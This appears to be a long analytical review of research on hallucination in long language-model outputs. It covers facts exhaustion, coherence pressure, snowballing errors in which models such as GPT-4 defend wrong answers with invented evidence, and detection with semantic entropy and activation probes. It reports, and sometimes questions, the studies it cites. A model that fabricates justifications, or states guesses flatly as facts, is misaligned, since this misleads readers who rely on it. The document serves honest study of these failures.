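If a model runs out of facts as it writes, the end of a text should be its least accurate part. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, looked for this pattern in summaries, where the model is given the source text. They gave four models Wikipedia text of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and asked for summaries of up to 30 percent of that length. They divided each summary into fifths and scored each fifth's faithfulness to the source from 0 to 1. The table averages the results for two of the models over the eight source lengths.

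| Part of the summary | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Second | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Third | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Fourth | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Last fifth | 0.62 | 0.82 |

Llama's summaries became steadily less faithful from beginning to end. Mistral's were least faithful at the beginning for most source lengths, and the last fifth was the worst for only two of the eight lengths. Human-written summaries of news articles became less faithful in the middle but recovered at the end, so a weak ending is not inherent in summarising. In Llama's summaries of the same kind of article, faithfulness fell below 0.6 in the final part.

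Facts exhaustion does not easily explain Llama's decline. A summary at most 30 percent as long as its source leaves plenty of facts unused, and the model can read them in the source instead of recalling them. Llama could have used up the most prominent facts and handled minor ones less well. But three of the four models, all except Mistral, also declined towards the end of summaries of only 100 to 200 words, and the size of that decline hardly depended on the length of the source. Being near the end of a summary therefore seems to matter separately from how much the model has already written.

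One possibility is that endings draw conclusions, which would suit the coherence account. Unfortunately, the scoring method handles conclusions badly. Yang and colleagues compared each atomic claim $a$ with every sentence $d$ of the source $D$ and kept the best match:

$$\text{score}(a) = \max_{d \in D} \text{Entail}(a, d)$$

where Entail is a model's estimate of how strongly the sentence implies the claim. A true claim that combines two source sentences can get a low score, because neither sentence implies it alone. Some of the drop could therefore come from true connections that the method failed to recognise. The human summaries went through the same scoring and still recovered, but they came from a news dataset whose summaries are mostly lists of highlights, which seldom need a conclusion.

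Yang and colleagues suggest instead that a model increasingly relies on its own text rather than the source. In Llama, the final sentence of a summary received nearly four times as much attention (the weight a model gives to each part of its input) as the first or middle one. In Mistral, the three received similar amounts. Comparing two models can't establish the cause, but the explanation fits their finding that the decline nearly disappears when Llama summarises the source in chunks and merges the summaries.

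In an earlier study, *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) asked five models to summarise in bullet points what several documents said about a topic. After the third point, the later a point came, the less often it was correct. The first three didn't follow this pattern because broad opening remarks lowered the score. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash tended to finish with one or two concluding "takeaway" points, which the researchers tentatively attribute to discourse coherence or to imitation of the documents.

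Those takeaways were connecting claims, but few can have been fabricated. The automatic evaluation counted a point as hallucinated if it matched none of the expected points, even if it was true. Belem and colleagues checked more than 700 points by hand and found that most of the errors were uninformative, off topic or otherwise contrary to the instructions. Fabrications made up at most 9 percent of any model's errors on news articles.

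According to *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (2026), unsupported details in long image captions are most common in the middle two quarters, where models add fine attributes and relationships. The last quarter contains many more generic sentences, such as "the overall atmosphere is calm and pleasant". In three of the six models tested, the last quarter had fewer hallucinations than the first.

A model that has little left to report can therefore pad its text without inventing anything specific, as GPT-4o did when it called Southern California "vibrant and culturally rich". This may be why studies disagree about whether hallucinations become more common later in a text. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) reports no systematic rise towards the end of the texts it examined, which is what we would expect if those texts ended in padding.

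### Testing for exhausted facts

Zhao and colleagues found that early errors had only a weak, short-lived effect on later ones. Two of their other experiments try to separate the effect of a text's length from that of the supply of facts. In the first, GPT-4o wrote a biography in two sections. It began with a section of 100 to 500 words on the person's early life or personal life, then wrote about 200 words on their career. The researchers scored only the career section.

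The model's career section was about 92.5 percent accurate however much text came before it, at least over a few hundred words. Its accuracy was 92.50 percent after about 100 words on early life and 92.26 percent after about 400. When the preceding section on personal life was longer, accuracy rose slightly, from 92.49 to 92.79 percent.

This is also mild evidence against the coherence explanation. If models invent details to connect a passage to earlier ones, a longer childhood section should have made the career section less accurate, because the model had more to connect it to. But the career section may not have needed many such connections, since a list of jobs makes sense without any reference to childhood.

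The second experiment held the total length at about 400 words. The model wrote either about a single topic or about two topics in equal parts. Both conditions included both topics of each pair, and the two-topic prompts used both orders.

| Pair of topics | 400 words on one | 200 words on each |
|---|---|---|
| Early life and career | 86.02% | 88.27% |
| Early life and personal life | 82.49% | 85.35% |

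Dividing the words improved precision by 2.25 to 2.86 points across all the pairs. Zhao and colleagues conclude that facts exhaustion is the main reason precision declines in longer texts.

The result does show that errors depend on how much the model writes about one topic rather than on the total length of the text. It can also explain why the error rate in ordinary biographies stayed nearly constant after the first hundred words, because a model free to choose its material can move on to a new topic before exhausting the old one.

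But "exhaustion" is a strong word. If the first 200 words on early life or personal life were 85.35 percent correct and all 400 were 82.49 percent correct, the second 200 were still about 79.6 percent correct. The model continued to produce mostly true statements, but with more errors among them. Topic made a bigger difference than the extra length, since 200 words about a career were about 7 percentage points more accurate than 200 words about early or personal life. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't observe the model's knowledge directly and inferred from the output that it was running out.

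Exhaustion also implies that the model chooses what to say first. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) removed that choice by asking 16 small models for five specific facts about each of 600 subjects, once in a single long question and once in five short ones. In the long answers, accuracy fell from 51.3 percent for the first fact requested to 30.1 percent for the fifth. Almost all the models did better overall when they got the questions separately, so in the long answers they got some facts wrong that they could have supplied.

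Lack of knowledge can't explain why a model gets a fact wrong in a long answer and right in a short one. The decline in accuracy by position is less clear evidence, because the later questions may have been harder. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the questions from Wikipedia articles, and it may have started with basic facts and moved on to obscure ones. Shuffling each set of five questions would show whether this caused the decline. Ul Islam and colleagues suggest that several requests at once put a growing load on the model, but GPT-4o's steady performance on careers shows that this doesn't happen with every model and every kind of long text.

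### Invented objects in picture descriptions

Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) most directly attribute errors in longer texts to coherence. Their paper, *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, is about large vision-language models, which take a picture as input and write about it. They argue that these models invent objects because a longer response depends more on context "for coherence and completeness", not because of length itself.

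In one example, LLaVA-1.5 describes a picture of a harbour. After describing the boats, it adds a few people "likely enjoying the view or attending to their boats", although there are no people in the picture. It then uses these invented people in its conclusion, which describes the sense of community that they and the boats create.

To measure where such objects appear, the researchers gave each one a position score:

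$$\text{PoScore} = \frac{\text{position of the object in the text}}{\text{length of the text}}$$

The score is close to 0 at the start of a description and 1 at the end. For each of three models, a randomly chosen invented object came later than a randomly chosen real one about 71 percent of the time.

The researchers then changed the context in two ways. First, they cropped 50 pictures to a central square covering about a third of the original area and re-annotated the remaining objects by hand. Second, they left the picture uncropped but added two sentences describing it to the prompt and asked for any other details. Both changes made invented objects appear earlier. A follow-up compared prompts with zero, one or two sentences of description, keeping every prompt four sentences long. The more the prompt had already described, the earlier invented objects appeared.

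Zheng, Qian and colleagues explain this by the model's tendency to give complete responses. Cropping the image leaves fewer objects to recognise, and the added description rules out objects the model would otherwise mention, so it starts extrapolating sooner to fill out its response.

Facts exhaustion predicts the same shift. Suppose a model always writes 100 words, with real objects in the first 60 and invented ones spread evenly over the last 40. The invented objects then have an average position of 0.8. If cropping leaves only enough real objects for 30 words, and the model still writes 100, the average falls to 0.65. It falls because the model has fewer real objects to describe, even though the need for a complete text is unchanged. The position score also shows only that the model started inventing objects sooner, not whether it invented more of them.

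The prompts encouraged the models to continue. Those with a single sentence of description ended with "Even if it seems unimportant, it might still be worth mentioning." As with the students' bad days, the models may have invented some details just to comply with the prompt.

For the coherence half of their explanation, the researchers used attention maps, which show how much weight a model places on each part of the picture when it names an object. They hypothesize that a model must attend to relevant regions to stay consistent with what it has written, but also to other regions to avoid repeating itself. When it can't do both, they suggest, its attention scatters and it invents something.

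They compared the maps for pairs of objects in the same description, using cosine similarity:

$$\text{sim}(A_i, A_j) = \frac{A_i \cdot A_j}{\lVert A_i \rVert \, \lVert A_j \rVert}$$

Two attention maps with the same pattern have a similarity score of 1. Pairs of invented objects had more similar maps than pairs of real objects. The printed examples suggest that this is because the model's attention concentrates on a real object's location but spreads thinly over the whole picture for an invented object.

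That pattern can arise without any conflict between consistency and repetition. A model attends to one part of the picture when it names a boat and to another when it names a lighthouse, but when it names people who aren't in the picture, there is no matching part to attend to. We would expect diffuse attention for any missing object, whether the model invented it to complete the text, through habit or by a random choice of words. Measuring attention may help to detect invented objects, but it doesn't show why the model invented them.

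The researchers also gave each model five different prompts for the same picture and checked which invented objects recurred. Objects that appeared in only one of the five responses made up about 30 percent of the total, but that total counts an object once for every response it appears in. Out of 100 such appearances, 30 would belong to one-time objects, and the other 70 would belong to between 14 objects (if each appeared five times) and 35 (if each appeared twice). So between 46 and 68 percent of the different objects appeared only once.

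Even so, recurrence on this scale is hard to attribute to chance, and it fits poorly with the coherence account. An object invented to fit the preceding text should change when that text changes. Objects that recur under different prompts probably come from associations with the picture, such as the association between harbours and people.

Coherence also has a different meaning in this study because the researchers include avoiding repetition. This pushes a writer towards new material, but that material doesn't have to connect anything. The description of the boats made sense before the model added people to the harbour, and the model gave those people a purpose only after introducing them.

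### Knowing less and writing more

Facts exhaustion and the demand for a complete text answer different questions. Exhaustion concerns when a model has nothing reliable left to say, and the demand for completeness concerns why it keeps writing after that point. A simple formula shows how they combine. Suppose a model knows $K$ facts about a topic, uses them first, and writes $n$ claims in all. If a share $g$ of its guesses is false, the share of false claims in the text is

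$$e = g \times \max\left(0, \frac{n-K}{n}\right)$$

If 20 facts are known and half of all guesses are false, a text of 20 claims has no errors of this kind, but in a text of 40 claims, 25 percent of the claims are errors. More known facts (a higher $K$) or a shorter text (a lower $n$) could prevent these errors. Zhao and colleagues' name for the problem emphasizes $K$, and Zheng, Qian and colleagues' account emphasizes $n$, but the errors depend on both.

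The user often determines $n$, for example by asking for 400 words. Otherwise, $n$ depends on when the model stops. Yue, Zhang and Jin (2024) found in *Less is More* that LLaVA-1.5 determines when to stop partly by comparing its text with the picture. The model became more likely to stop when they blurred the picture with noise, and less likely when they added a second, unrelated picture or hid the first 30 tokens of the description.

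If a model always stopped once it had described everything it could see, cropping a picture would make its description shorter instead of making it invent details sooner. Yue and colleagues argue that training weakens this ability to stop. The example descriptions used in training often include details too small for the model to see, so it learns to keep writing after it has described everything it can recognise. On this account, the pressure to be complete comes more from habit and training than from what the text needs to be coherent.

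Stopping sooner removes many errors, but it can also remove a good deal of correct information. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (2026) examines models that had received extra training to reduce hallucinations. For three of them, stopping the original model earlier reproduced 61, 77 and 86 percent of the improvement on CHAIR, a standard test for invented objects. On a second test, the range was 20 to 103 percent. In *Controlling Vocabulary, Syntax, and Length in Image Descriptions* (2026), ending a description at the first sentence that satisfied the request raised the precision of one model's claims by 1.4 points but lowered its coverage of important facts by 4.8.

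A limited supply of facts about each topic easily explains why GPT-4o became more accurate when it divided 400 words between two topics. The demand for completeness can't explain this, because the required length was the same and the two-topic text even needed an extra transition.

In the opposite case, a model has no relevant facts from the start. Belem and colleagues asked models to summarize topics that the documents never discussed, and told them to write "No insights found" if there was nothing relevant. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a summary anyway in up to 79 percent of cases and GPT-4o in up to 44 percent. Some of these summaries may have been true statements about other topics, since that was a common error in the study. The models had no relevant facts to run out of, and a list of bullet points has no plot to complete. They answered because the prompt asked for a summary. These are old models,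 but the result shows that a lack of facts isn't always enough to stop a model from writing.

Neither explanation accounts for what the model writes once it continues. A model can lengthen a description with a sentence about the calm atmosphere just as well as with an invented person. The need for coherence would help explain the choice if models were found to prefer inventions that connect other facts. None of the experiments on length tested this, because they counted wrong claims or wrong objects without separating invented causes and motives from other errors.

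### Separating the explanations

In most of these experiments, as a model runs out of facts, it also runs out of known connections between them. For example, once it has used everything it knows about a person's childhood, it has no known reasons left for what happened then. A better experiment would vary the available facts and connections independently.

To test whether the need for coherence makes models invent details, researchers could write dossiers about fictional people, so that the model can't draw on its memory, and ask for a 300-word life story based on each. Some dossiers would contain 100 facts but no reason for any event. Others would contain only 15 facts, including the reason for every event. Annotators would then check each claim against the dossier and mark whether it was a connecting claim.

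| Dossier | If facts run out | If coherence drives invention |
|---|---|---|
| 100 facts, no reasons | few fabricated details | invented causes and motives |
| 15 facts, all reasons given | many fabricated details of every kind, mostly late in the text | few invented causes or motives |

Both effects could appear at once, and the experiment would show how large each one is. Two variations would help to interpret the results. In the first, half the prompts for the short dossiers would let the model stop once it had used all the facts. If the fabricated details then disappeared, the demand for 300 words had produced them. In the second, the model would turn each long dossier into a list of separate notes of the same length. The notes don't have to connect, so a model that still invents motives is probably following the conventions of biography.

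The long dossiers are the harder test for the coherence account. Suppose one includes the facts that a woman left her law firm in 1994 and opened a bakery in 1995, but not her reasons. The model could easily fill 300 words with the other 98 facts and leave the career change unexplained.

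## Does one fabrication lead to the next?

Suppose a model invents an illness to explain why the lawyer left her firm. The rest of her life story now has to fit the illness, so the model may add a diagnosis, a doctor's advice and a slow recovery. Language models sometimes invent evidence for an earlier mistake, most clearly when they answer yes-or-no questions. In biographies and other long texts, false claims also tend to come one after another, but much of that pattern may have nothing to do with the content of the first one.

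### Answer first, explain later

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) named the effect in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. Every question in a set has the same right answer, and a model that gives the wrong one can defend it only with a false claim that is easy to check. The table shows GPT-4's results.

| Question | Right answer | What a wrong answer needs | Wrong answers | False claims later rejected |
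|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? | yes | a factor | 374 | 346 |
| Did this state ever have a senator who attended this college? | no | a senator | 435 | 323 |
| Do these 12 flights connect these two cities? | no | a route | 442 | 417 |

GPT-4 and ChatGPT began more than 95 percent of their responses with "Yes" or "No". The first word was often a guess, because the computation a model does before each token is too limited to work through a flight map or test a large number for factors. On average, ChatGPT got 60 percent of the questions wrong and GPT-4 got 83 percent wrong. Both models then justified every wrong answer. For example, GPT-4 said that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but 13 × 745 is 9,685.

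Zhang and colleagues then opened a new session and asked the same model about the false claim alone, for instance whether 13 divides the number. ChatGPT rejected 67 percent of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87 percent.

A made-up factor is a connecting claim, because it is there only to support the answer. If the model rejects that factor when asked about it separately, ignorance can't easily explain the error. Zhang and colleagues argue that once "No" is in the text, "coherence would require commitment to that choice through the subsequent justification".

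The prime numbers are weaker evidence of this than the other two sets. A prime has no factors to find, so "no" was the right answer to every follow-up question and also the wrong answer to the original question. A model with a habit of answering "no" to questions about large numbers would call every prime composite and then reject every factor. GPT-4 came close to this when the researchers repeated the test in March 2024. It got 494 of the 500 primes wrong and rejected its own factors in 478 of those cases. The flights and senators don't have this problem because the model had to switch from "yes" to "no".

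Adding "Let's think step by step" to the questions cut GPT-4's wrong answers from 1,251 to 58, and the false claims it later rejected from 1,086 to 55. We would expect this if answering first leads the model to produce false evidence. But working through the steps also helps a model find the right answer, which it can support without false evidence.

The 2024 version of *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* added a third model, LLaMA-2-70B-chat, which rejected 94 percent of its false claims. The paper also made the questions harder by combining three into one, such as asking whether any of three numbers is not prime. Even with the step-by-step instruction, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got more than half of these wrong, and in over 65 percent of those cases they later rejected their own evidence. Zhang and colleagues read the responses and found that the models had again committed to answers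 too early.

### Exposure bias

Zhang and colleagues think snowballing probably results from exposure bias, a mismatch between how a model learns and how it writes. In training, a model predicts each word of an existing text from the words before it. When it writes, it predicts each word partly from words it has already written, including any mistakes. Earlier researchers had linked this mismatch to accumulating errors in machine translation.

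According to the 2024 version, the training texts make the problem worse because they rarely show anyone changing their mind. A person who makes a mistake in a draft usually deletes it, so the published text contains neither the mistake nor the correction. A model trained on such texts is less likely to follow a false statement with "Sorry, that was incorrect". Zhang and colleagues suggest training models on examples that include such corrections.

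Exposure bias could make errors spread in two ways. In the coherence account, a model that has written something false may go on to support it, because sentences usually support or develop the ones before them. But a text with one mistake is also more likely than average to contain others, on any subject. A model that has learned this may add errors unrelated to the first, which we can call plain conditioning on error. To distinguish the two, researchers have to check whether the second error depends on what the first one said.

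### Errors that support nothing

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found that errors spread in a task with no story to keep coherent. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. Before testing a later step, they replaced some of the model's earlier totals with wrong ones. They counted a step as correct if the model added the right number, even to a wrong total.

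The more wrong totals the history contained, the less accurate the models were at step 100. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect after a correct history but less accurate after a faulty one. The need for coherence can't explain this, because a wrong total at step 40 is no reason to add wrongly at step 100. *Research report incorrectness cascades corrected*, a study on the forum LessWrong, found the same tendency in a series of separate questions. The effect was stronger when the prompt told the model to match the accuracy of its previous answers, which suggests that models can treat earlier mistakes as an example to follow.

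But Sinha and colleagues also found that Qwen3 models were unaffected if they reasoned before each answer, even when all the earlier totals were wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those totals, which may be why.

### Mistakes inside the reasoning

Reasoning seems to give less protection when the mistake is in the reasoning itself. In *TuringSpace*, which tests models on interactive CAPTCHAs (the puzzles websites use to keep out bots), failures began with a wrong belief in the first steps, such as a misreading of the screen. More than four fifths of the reasoning then built on that belief. Sometimes a model worked out the correct solution and still went back to its first belief. Invented evidence was especially common in those cases. Conditioning on error alone doesn't easily explain why a model returns to one particular mistake.

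Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, came closest to repeating Zhang and colleagues' separate check on a reasoning model. They gave 2,500 problems from a mathematics dataset to two small models, one of them trained to reason at length. When an answer was wrong, a larger model located the faulty step and turned any factual error in it into a separate question. In nearly 70 percent of the faulty solutions, the small model answered that question correctly. With a different judge, the share for the model without the extra reasoning training was lower, at 59 percent (21.0 of the 35.6 percent of problems that went wrong).

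So the surrounding text can lead a model to get a fact wrong that it gets right in isolation. But text without mistakes can also have this effect. When Hu and colleagues added irrelevant conditions to grade-school problems, the reasoning model's accuracy fell from 94.8 to 81.5 percent. Also, a model that gets a fact right only some of the time may get it right simply because it is asked again.

Two other studies show how much the answer depends on what the reasoning says early on, but they don't show that one error causes another. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports that a wrong first step is usually followed by a wrong answer, but a hard question can cause both. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), removing the written reasoning changed at most 20 percent of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. Substituting faulty reasoning changed more answers,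 including over half on a task about anachronisms for every model tested. These models could often answer without written reasoning, but they followed faulty reasoning when it was supplied.

False statements in a prompt also mislead recent models. *PHRBench* (2026) added either a true or a false statement to science and programming questions. Across 18 models, accuracy averaged 7.7 percentage points lower with the false statement than with the true one, and GPT-5.2 dropped from 61.6 to 44.7 percent. The true statement may have helped, so the difference could overstate the harm done by the false one. It may also be reasonable for a model to give more weight to a user's prompt than to its own guess, so the result doesn't show how a model's own fabrications affect what it writes next.

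### A wrong birth date

Zhang and colleagues suspected that snowballing happens in open-ended writing too. Zhao and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o's biographies and found little sign of it.

They marked each claim in a biography as 1 if it was false and 0 if it was true, then calculated the autocorrelation, which measures how well one claim's mark predicts the mark of a later claim. A value of 0 means the first mark doesn't help predict the second, and 1 means it predicts the second perfectly. The autocorrelation was about 0.1 for neighbouring claims and close to zero for claims further apart.

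Zhao and colleagues call this effect weak, but it is larger than it sounds. In a long text with a steady error rate, the autocorrelation between neighbours equals a difference between two probabilities:

$$r_1 = P(\text{false} \mid \text{previous claim false}) - P(\text{false} \mid \text{previous claim true})$$

If 9 percent of all claims are false, an autocorrelation of 0.1 means that about 18 percent of claims that follow a false one are false, compared with 8 percent of those that follow a true one. A claim that follows a false one is therefore about twice as likely as usual to be false, although it is still probably true. Some pairs of consecutive false claims may be a single invention that the splitter divided in two.

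In the second test, Zhao and colleagues made the first sentence of each biography false, for example by moving Harrison Ford's birth from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943. GPT-4o then wrote the rest of each biography.

| Part of the biography | Original first sentence | Falsified first sentence |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 97.08% | 82.95% |
| Second sentence | 92.01% | 91.50% |
| Everything after the first sentence | 90.79% | 91.17% |

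Starting with a falsified sentence made almost no difference to what followed. This is evidence against the idea that a model makes more errors simply because the text already contains some, at least when it contains only a few. The falsified sentence was still 83 percent accurate, since it correctly called Ford an American actor, so the text contained only one or two false details before the model wrote nearly 60 more claims.

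The test is much less informative about coherence, because hardly anything in a biography depends on a birth date. Ford's films are the same whether he was born in 1942 or 1943, and no later sentence has to explain the date. But if the model falsely wrote that he gave up acting in 1985, it would have to explain why he stopped, describe what he did next, and either leave out his later films or account for his return.

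*MM-Snowball* (2026) comes closer to this situation, using conversations about pictures. A simulated user mentions something that isn't in the picture, then asks questions that require the model to reason about its causes or compare it with other things. Models tended to stay consistent with the false conversation instead of the picture. But the user both supplied the falsehood and asked for an explanation, so the models were also following instructions, like those that had to explain a student's bad day.

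### Disagreement with a stronger model

In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) argues that fabrications spread through long texts, and spread more in larger models. The study covers three families of open models with reasoning modes switched off. A version of Claude splits each response into claims and searches the web for evidence.

Chakrabarti compares the writing model $M$ with a stronger model $O$, usually a larger one from the same family. For each candidate word $x$, the disagreement between them is

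$$\delta(x) = \log P_M(x) - \log P_O(x)$$

where both probabilities depend on the text so far. A positive value means that the writing model gives the word a higher probability than the stronger model does. The average squared disagreement splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2] = \mathbb{E}[\delta]^2 + \mathrm{Var}[\delta]$$

Chakrabarti calls the average disagreement, $\mathbb{E}[\delta]$, the bias, and calls the variance of $\delta$ the risk. Suppose the next word is a birthplace. The writing model gives Boston and Chicago a probability of 0.5 each, and the stronger model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. Then $\delta$ is −0.47 for Boston and 0.92 for Chicago. The average is only 0.22 because the positive and negative values partly cancel out, but the variance is 0.48. A random choice between the cities could therefore move the text towards or away from the stronger model's most probable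 answer.

Once the writing model has picked Chicago, that word stays in the text and affects everything after it. According to Chakrabarti, this is how a passing risk turns into a lasting bias. At the start of the first false claim, the disagreement between the two models, the variance of that disagreement and the writing model's uncertainty all jumped. The uncertainty fell halfway back to normal within one token, while the variance took three to five. So for a few tokens, the writing model is confident while the stronger model still rates its options very differently.

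### Do larger models snowball more?

Chakrabarti's main evidence is a comparison of how often a claim is false after a false claim and after a true one. The table below covers only responses that contain both true and false claims, which is meant to exclude topics the model knows nothing about. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

| Qwen3 model | False after a true claim | False after a false claim | Ratio | Difference |
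|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 6 points |
| 1.7 billion | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 20 points |
| 4 billion | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 21 points |
| 8 billion | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 21 points |

The ratio between the two error rates rises with each increase in model size, but the difference between them hardly changes after the second model. After that, the ratio rises because larger models make fewer mistakes after true claims, which lowers its denominator. The ratio between the chances that the next claim is true shows the opposite trend. At 1.7 billion parameters, a true claim is about 1.6 times as likely after a true claim as after a false one, and at 8 billion it is 1.4 times as likely. The smallest model's error ratio could not have exceeded 1.35, even if every claim it made after a false one had been false.

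Chakrabarti's most striking figure, a 39-fold increase in how much accuracy deteriorates within a response, has the same weakness. It divides the rise in errors by the error rate at the start, which is low in large models. In biographies, errors rose by 7.1 percentage points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 22.3 points for the 32-billion one, about three times as much, according to a straight-line fit in the paper's appendix. The smaller model also started with 82.5 percent of its claims wrong, so it couldn't get much worse.

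Even the 21-point difference may not come from errors causing further errors. Suppose two responses contain 100 claims each, with 80 false claims in one and 20 in the other, and the errors fall at random within each response. Across both, 68 percent of the claims that follow a false claim are false, compared with 32 percent of those that follow a true one. The ratio is 2.1, although no error has influenced another. Chakrabarti's restriction would keep both responses, because each contains true and false claims. Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each claim with the average for its own response, which may be one reason they found a smaller difference.

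### Changing only the words in between

To test for a cause, Chakrabarti changed how the model picks its words between two claims. The new probabilities are

$$q(x) \propto P_M(x)\, e^{-\lambda(\delta(x)-\mu)^2 + \nu\,\delta(x)}$$

where $\mu$ is the original average disagreement. The first part of the exponent lowers the probability of words whose disagreement is far from the average in either direction, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. The second part tilts the probabilities until the average is back at $\mu$. The variance therefore shrinks while the average stays the same. In one version half of the variance remained, and in the other three quarters did.

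Chakrabarti selected texts with two false claims in a row, applied the formula to the words between them, and let the model continue. Web searches supported the new second claim in 21 to 60 percent of cases, depending on the model and the version.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the second claim had been false in every selected text. Almost any change that made the model write the passage again would have replaced some of those false claims with true ones. The earlier table gives a rough estimate of how many: after a false claim, the models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters wrote a true one 32, 40 and 50 percent of the time. With the intervention, the rates were 21 to 28 percent, 50 to 52 percent and 33 to 39 percent, so only the 4-billion-parameter model did better than this estimate. The selected texts were probably harder than average, since each had a run of errors,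 so a simple rewrite might have done worse on them than the estimate suggests. Chakrabarti did not test a simple rewrite, and each result is based on only 15 to 31 claims.

The weaker version of the intervention also prevented more false claims than the stronger one in six of the seven models. The stronger version removes more variance, so it should have prevented more if variance carries errors forward.

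A second experiment is more convincing. It applied the formula wherever the writing model gave an unusually low probability to the word the stronger model rated most likely, then measured the share of false claims in the rest of the response. With the best setting for each model, this share fell from 22 to 9 percent for Qwen3-14B and from 46 to 12 percent for Llama-3.2-3B. Settings meant to increase the variance brought no such improvement in the Qwen3 and OLMo models, which suggests that the gain didn't come just from rewriting the text. However, a software limit made the different increases identical, and in the Llama models it caused these settings to reduce the variance instead.

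The stronger model also contributes knowledge. When the writing model gives a word a much higher probability than the stronger model does, the word is often false, and the formula makes it less likely. Keeping the average disagreement fixed limits this help but doesn't remove it. The stronger model isn't reliably accurate, though, since a quarter of Qwen3-32B's own claims on the same type of prompt lacked support. Chakrabarti describes the results as an upper limit on what such a method could achieve, because anyone who has the stronger model could let it write the text instead.

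Claude's verdicts add further uncertainty because no person checked a sample of them. The same model judged the texts with and without the intervention, so many of its mistakes should cancel out in that comparison, but not in the ratios. Several true connecting claims in a row could look like a chain of fabrications, because web searches often fail to confirm such claims.

Chakrabarti also tested semantic entropy, which flags a claim when a model's repeated responses disagree about it. The scores were 28 to 34 percent lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first false claim in a run, although the later ones were almost four times as common. Chakrabarti concludes that the model can't detect this kind of error in itself.

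The scoring method may explain the low scores more simply. It compared each claim with 25 other responses to the same prompt and recorded whether each response supported it, contradicted it or did neither. If a response invents a film and then names its director, the other 25 probably mention neither. All 25 would then count as neutral, and since they would not differ, the director's score would be zero. The low scores may therefore reflect how specific the later inventions were, not how confident the model was.

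### Related errors and unrelated ones

Chakrabarti didn't record whether the second false claim was related to the first. A text that invents an illness and then a doctor counts the same as one that gets a birthplace wrong and then a graduation year. The proposed mechanism requires only that an unlikely word stays in the text, not that the two claims are connected. The results therefore don't favor the need for coherence over the simpler explanation that an error already in the text makes another more likely.

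Pressure for coherence is the better explanation for the invented flights and senators, because each one supports an answer the model has already given, but it can't explain the wrong running totals. For ordinary long texts, the most useful evidence is the claims that Min and colleagues' freelancers marked as irrelevant, nearly always because they depended on an earlier unsupported claim. These made up about a quarter of the errors for both ChatGPT and InstructGPT. Some were true on their own, and others may only have added detail to the first invention without defending it. The freelancers also didn't look for links among the remaining errors, so the share caused by pressure for coherence could be higher or lower than a quarter.

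## Does the model register that it is making something up?

Suppose a model writes that a lawyer left her firm because of burnout, with no support for this in its prompt or training. If the model represents the burnout internally the same way it represents well-known facts, it has made an error of knowledge, much like a person who misremembers. If it represents the burnout as a guess but still states it flatly, the error bears on honesty, because the model had information the reader needed and left it out.

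Researchers have found signals inside language models that separate many fabricated names and dates from real ones. A signal alone doesn't establish dishonesty, because an outside program may be able to read it even if it has no effect on what the model writes. Models also often reject their own false claims when asked about them separately, but this doesn't establish dishonesty either, because what a model can work out afterwards may differ from what it registered while writing.

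### Ten answers to one question

Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, uses only a model's output. A program asks the same question several times with random sampling and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. It then measures how widely the answers spread. If group $c$ contains $|c|$ of the $k$ answers, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{c} \frac{|c|}{k} \log \frac{|c|}{k}$$

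If all ten answers give the same molecular target for the drug sotorasib, the entropy is 0. If six give KRAS G12C and four give KRAS G12D, it is 0.67, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30. A high value suggests that the model is guessing.

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* applied this method to long texts by cutting each text off just before a name, date or similar detail, having the model continue ten times and comparing the continuations. For Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, the chance that a fabricated detail scored higher than a supported one (the AUC) was 71 percent. On trivia questions, the AUC was 81 percent.

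One likely reason for the gap is that a trivia question has one right answer, but a biography can continue in many true ways. After "Before entering politics, Ana Ruiz worked as", the continuations "a teacher" and "a bookkeeper" may both be correct, yet they count as disagreement. Conversely, after "She ran for mayor because", the model might write ten versions of "she wanted to help her community", and the entropy would be zero even if the motive were false. Chakrabarti also found that semantic entropy tends to be lower for fabrications that directly follow another one.

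### Reading the activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing each token. To train one for long texts, the same researchers asked models for answers about scientific topics, famous people and court cases, with as many specific details as possible. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each name, date, number and citation, and marked whether it found support. From these labels the probe learned a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that turn the activations $h_i$ at token $i$ into a probability of fabrication:

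$$p_i = \sigma(w \cdot h_i + b)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A detail's score is the highest among its tokens, because in "born in 2002" perhaps only the last digits are wrong. The activations exist as soon as the model processes a token, so the probe can flag a detail while the model is still writing.

The table gives the AUC for Llama-3.3-70B in percent. The adapters in the last row are small trainable additions to the model itself.

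| Method | Long factual texts | Long medical answers | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 71 | 60 | 81 |
| Probe | 87 | 87 | 95 |
| Probe with adapters | 90 | 91 | 98 |

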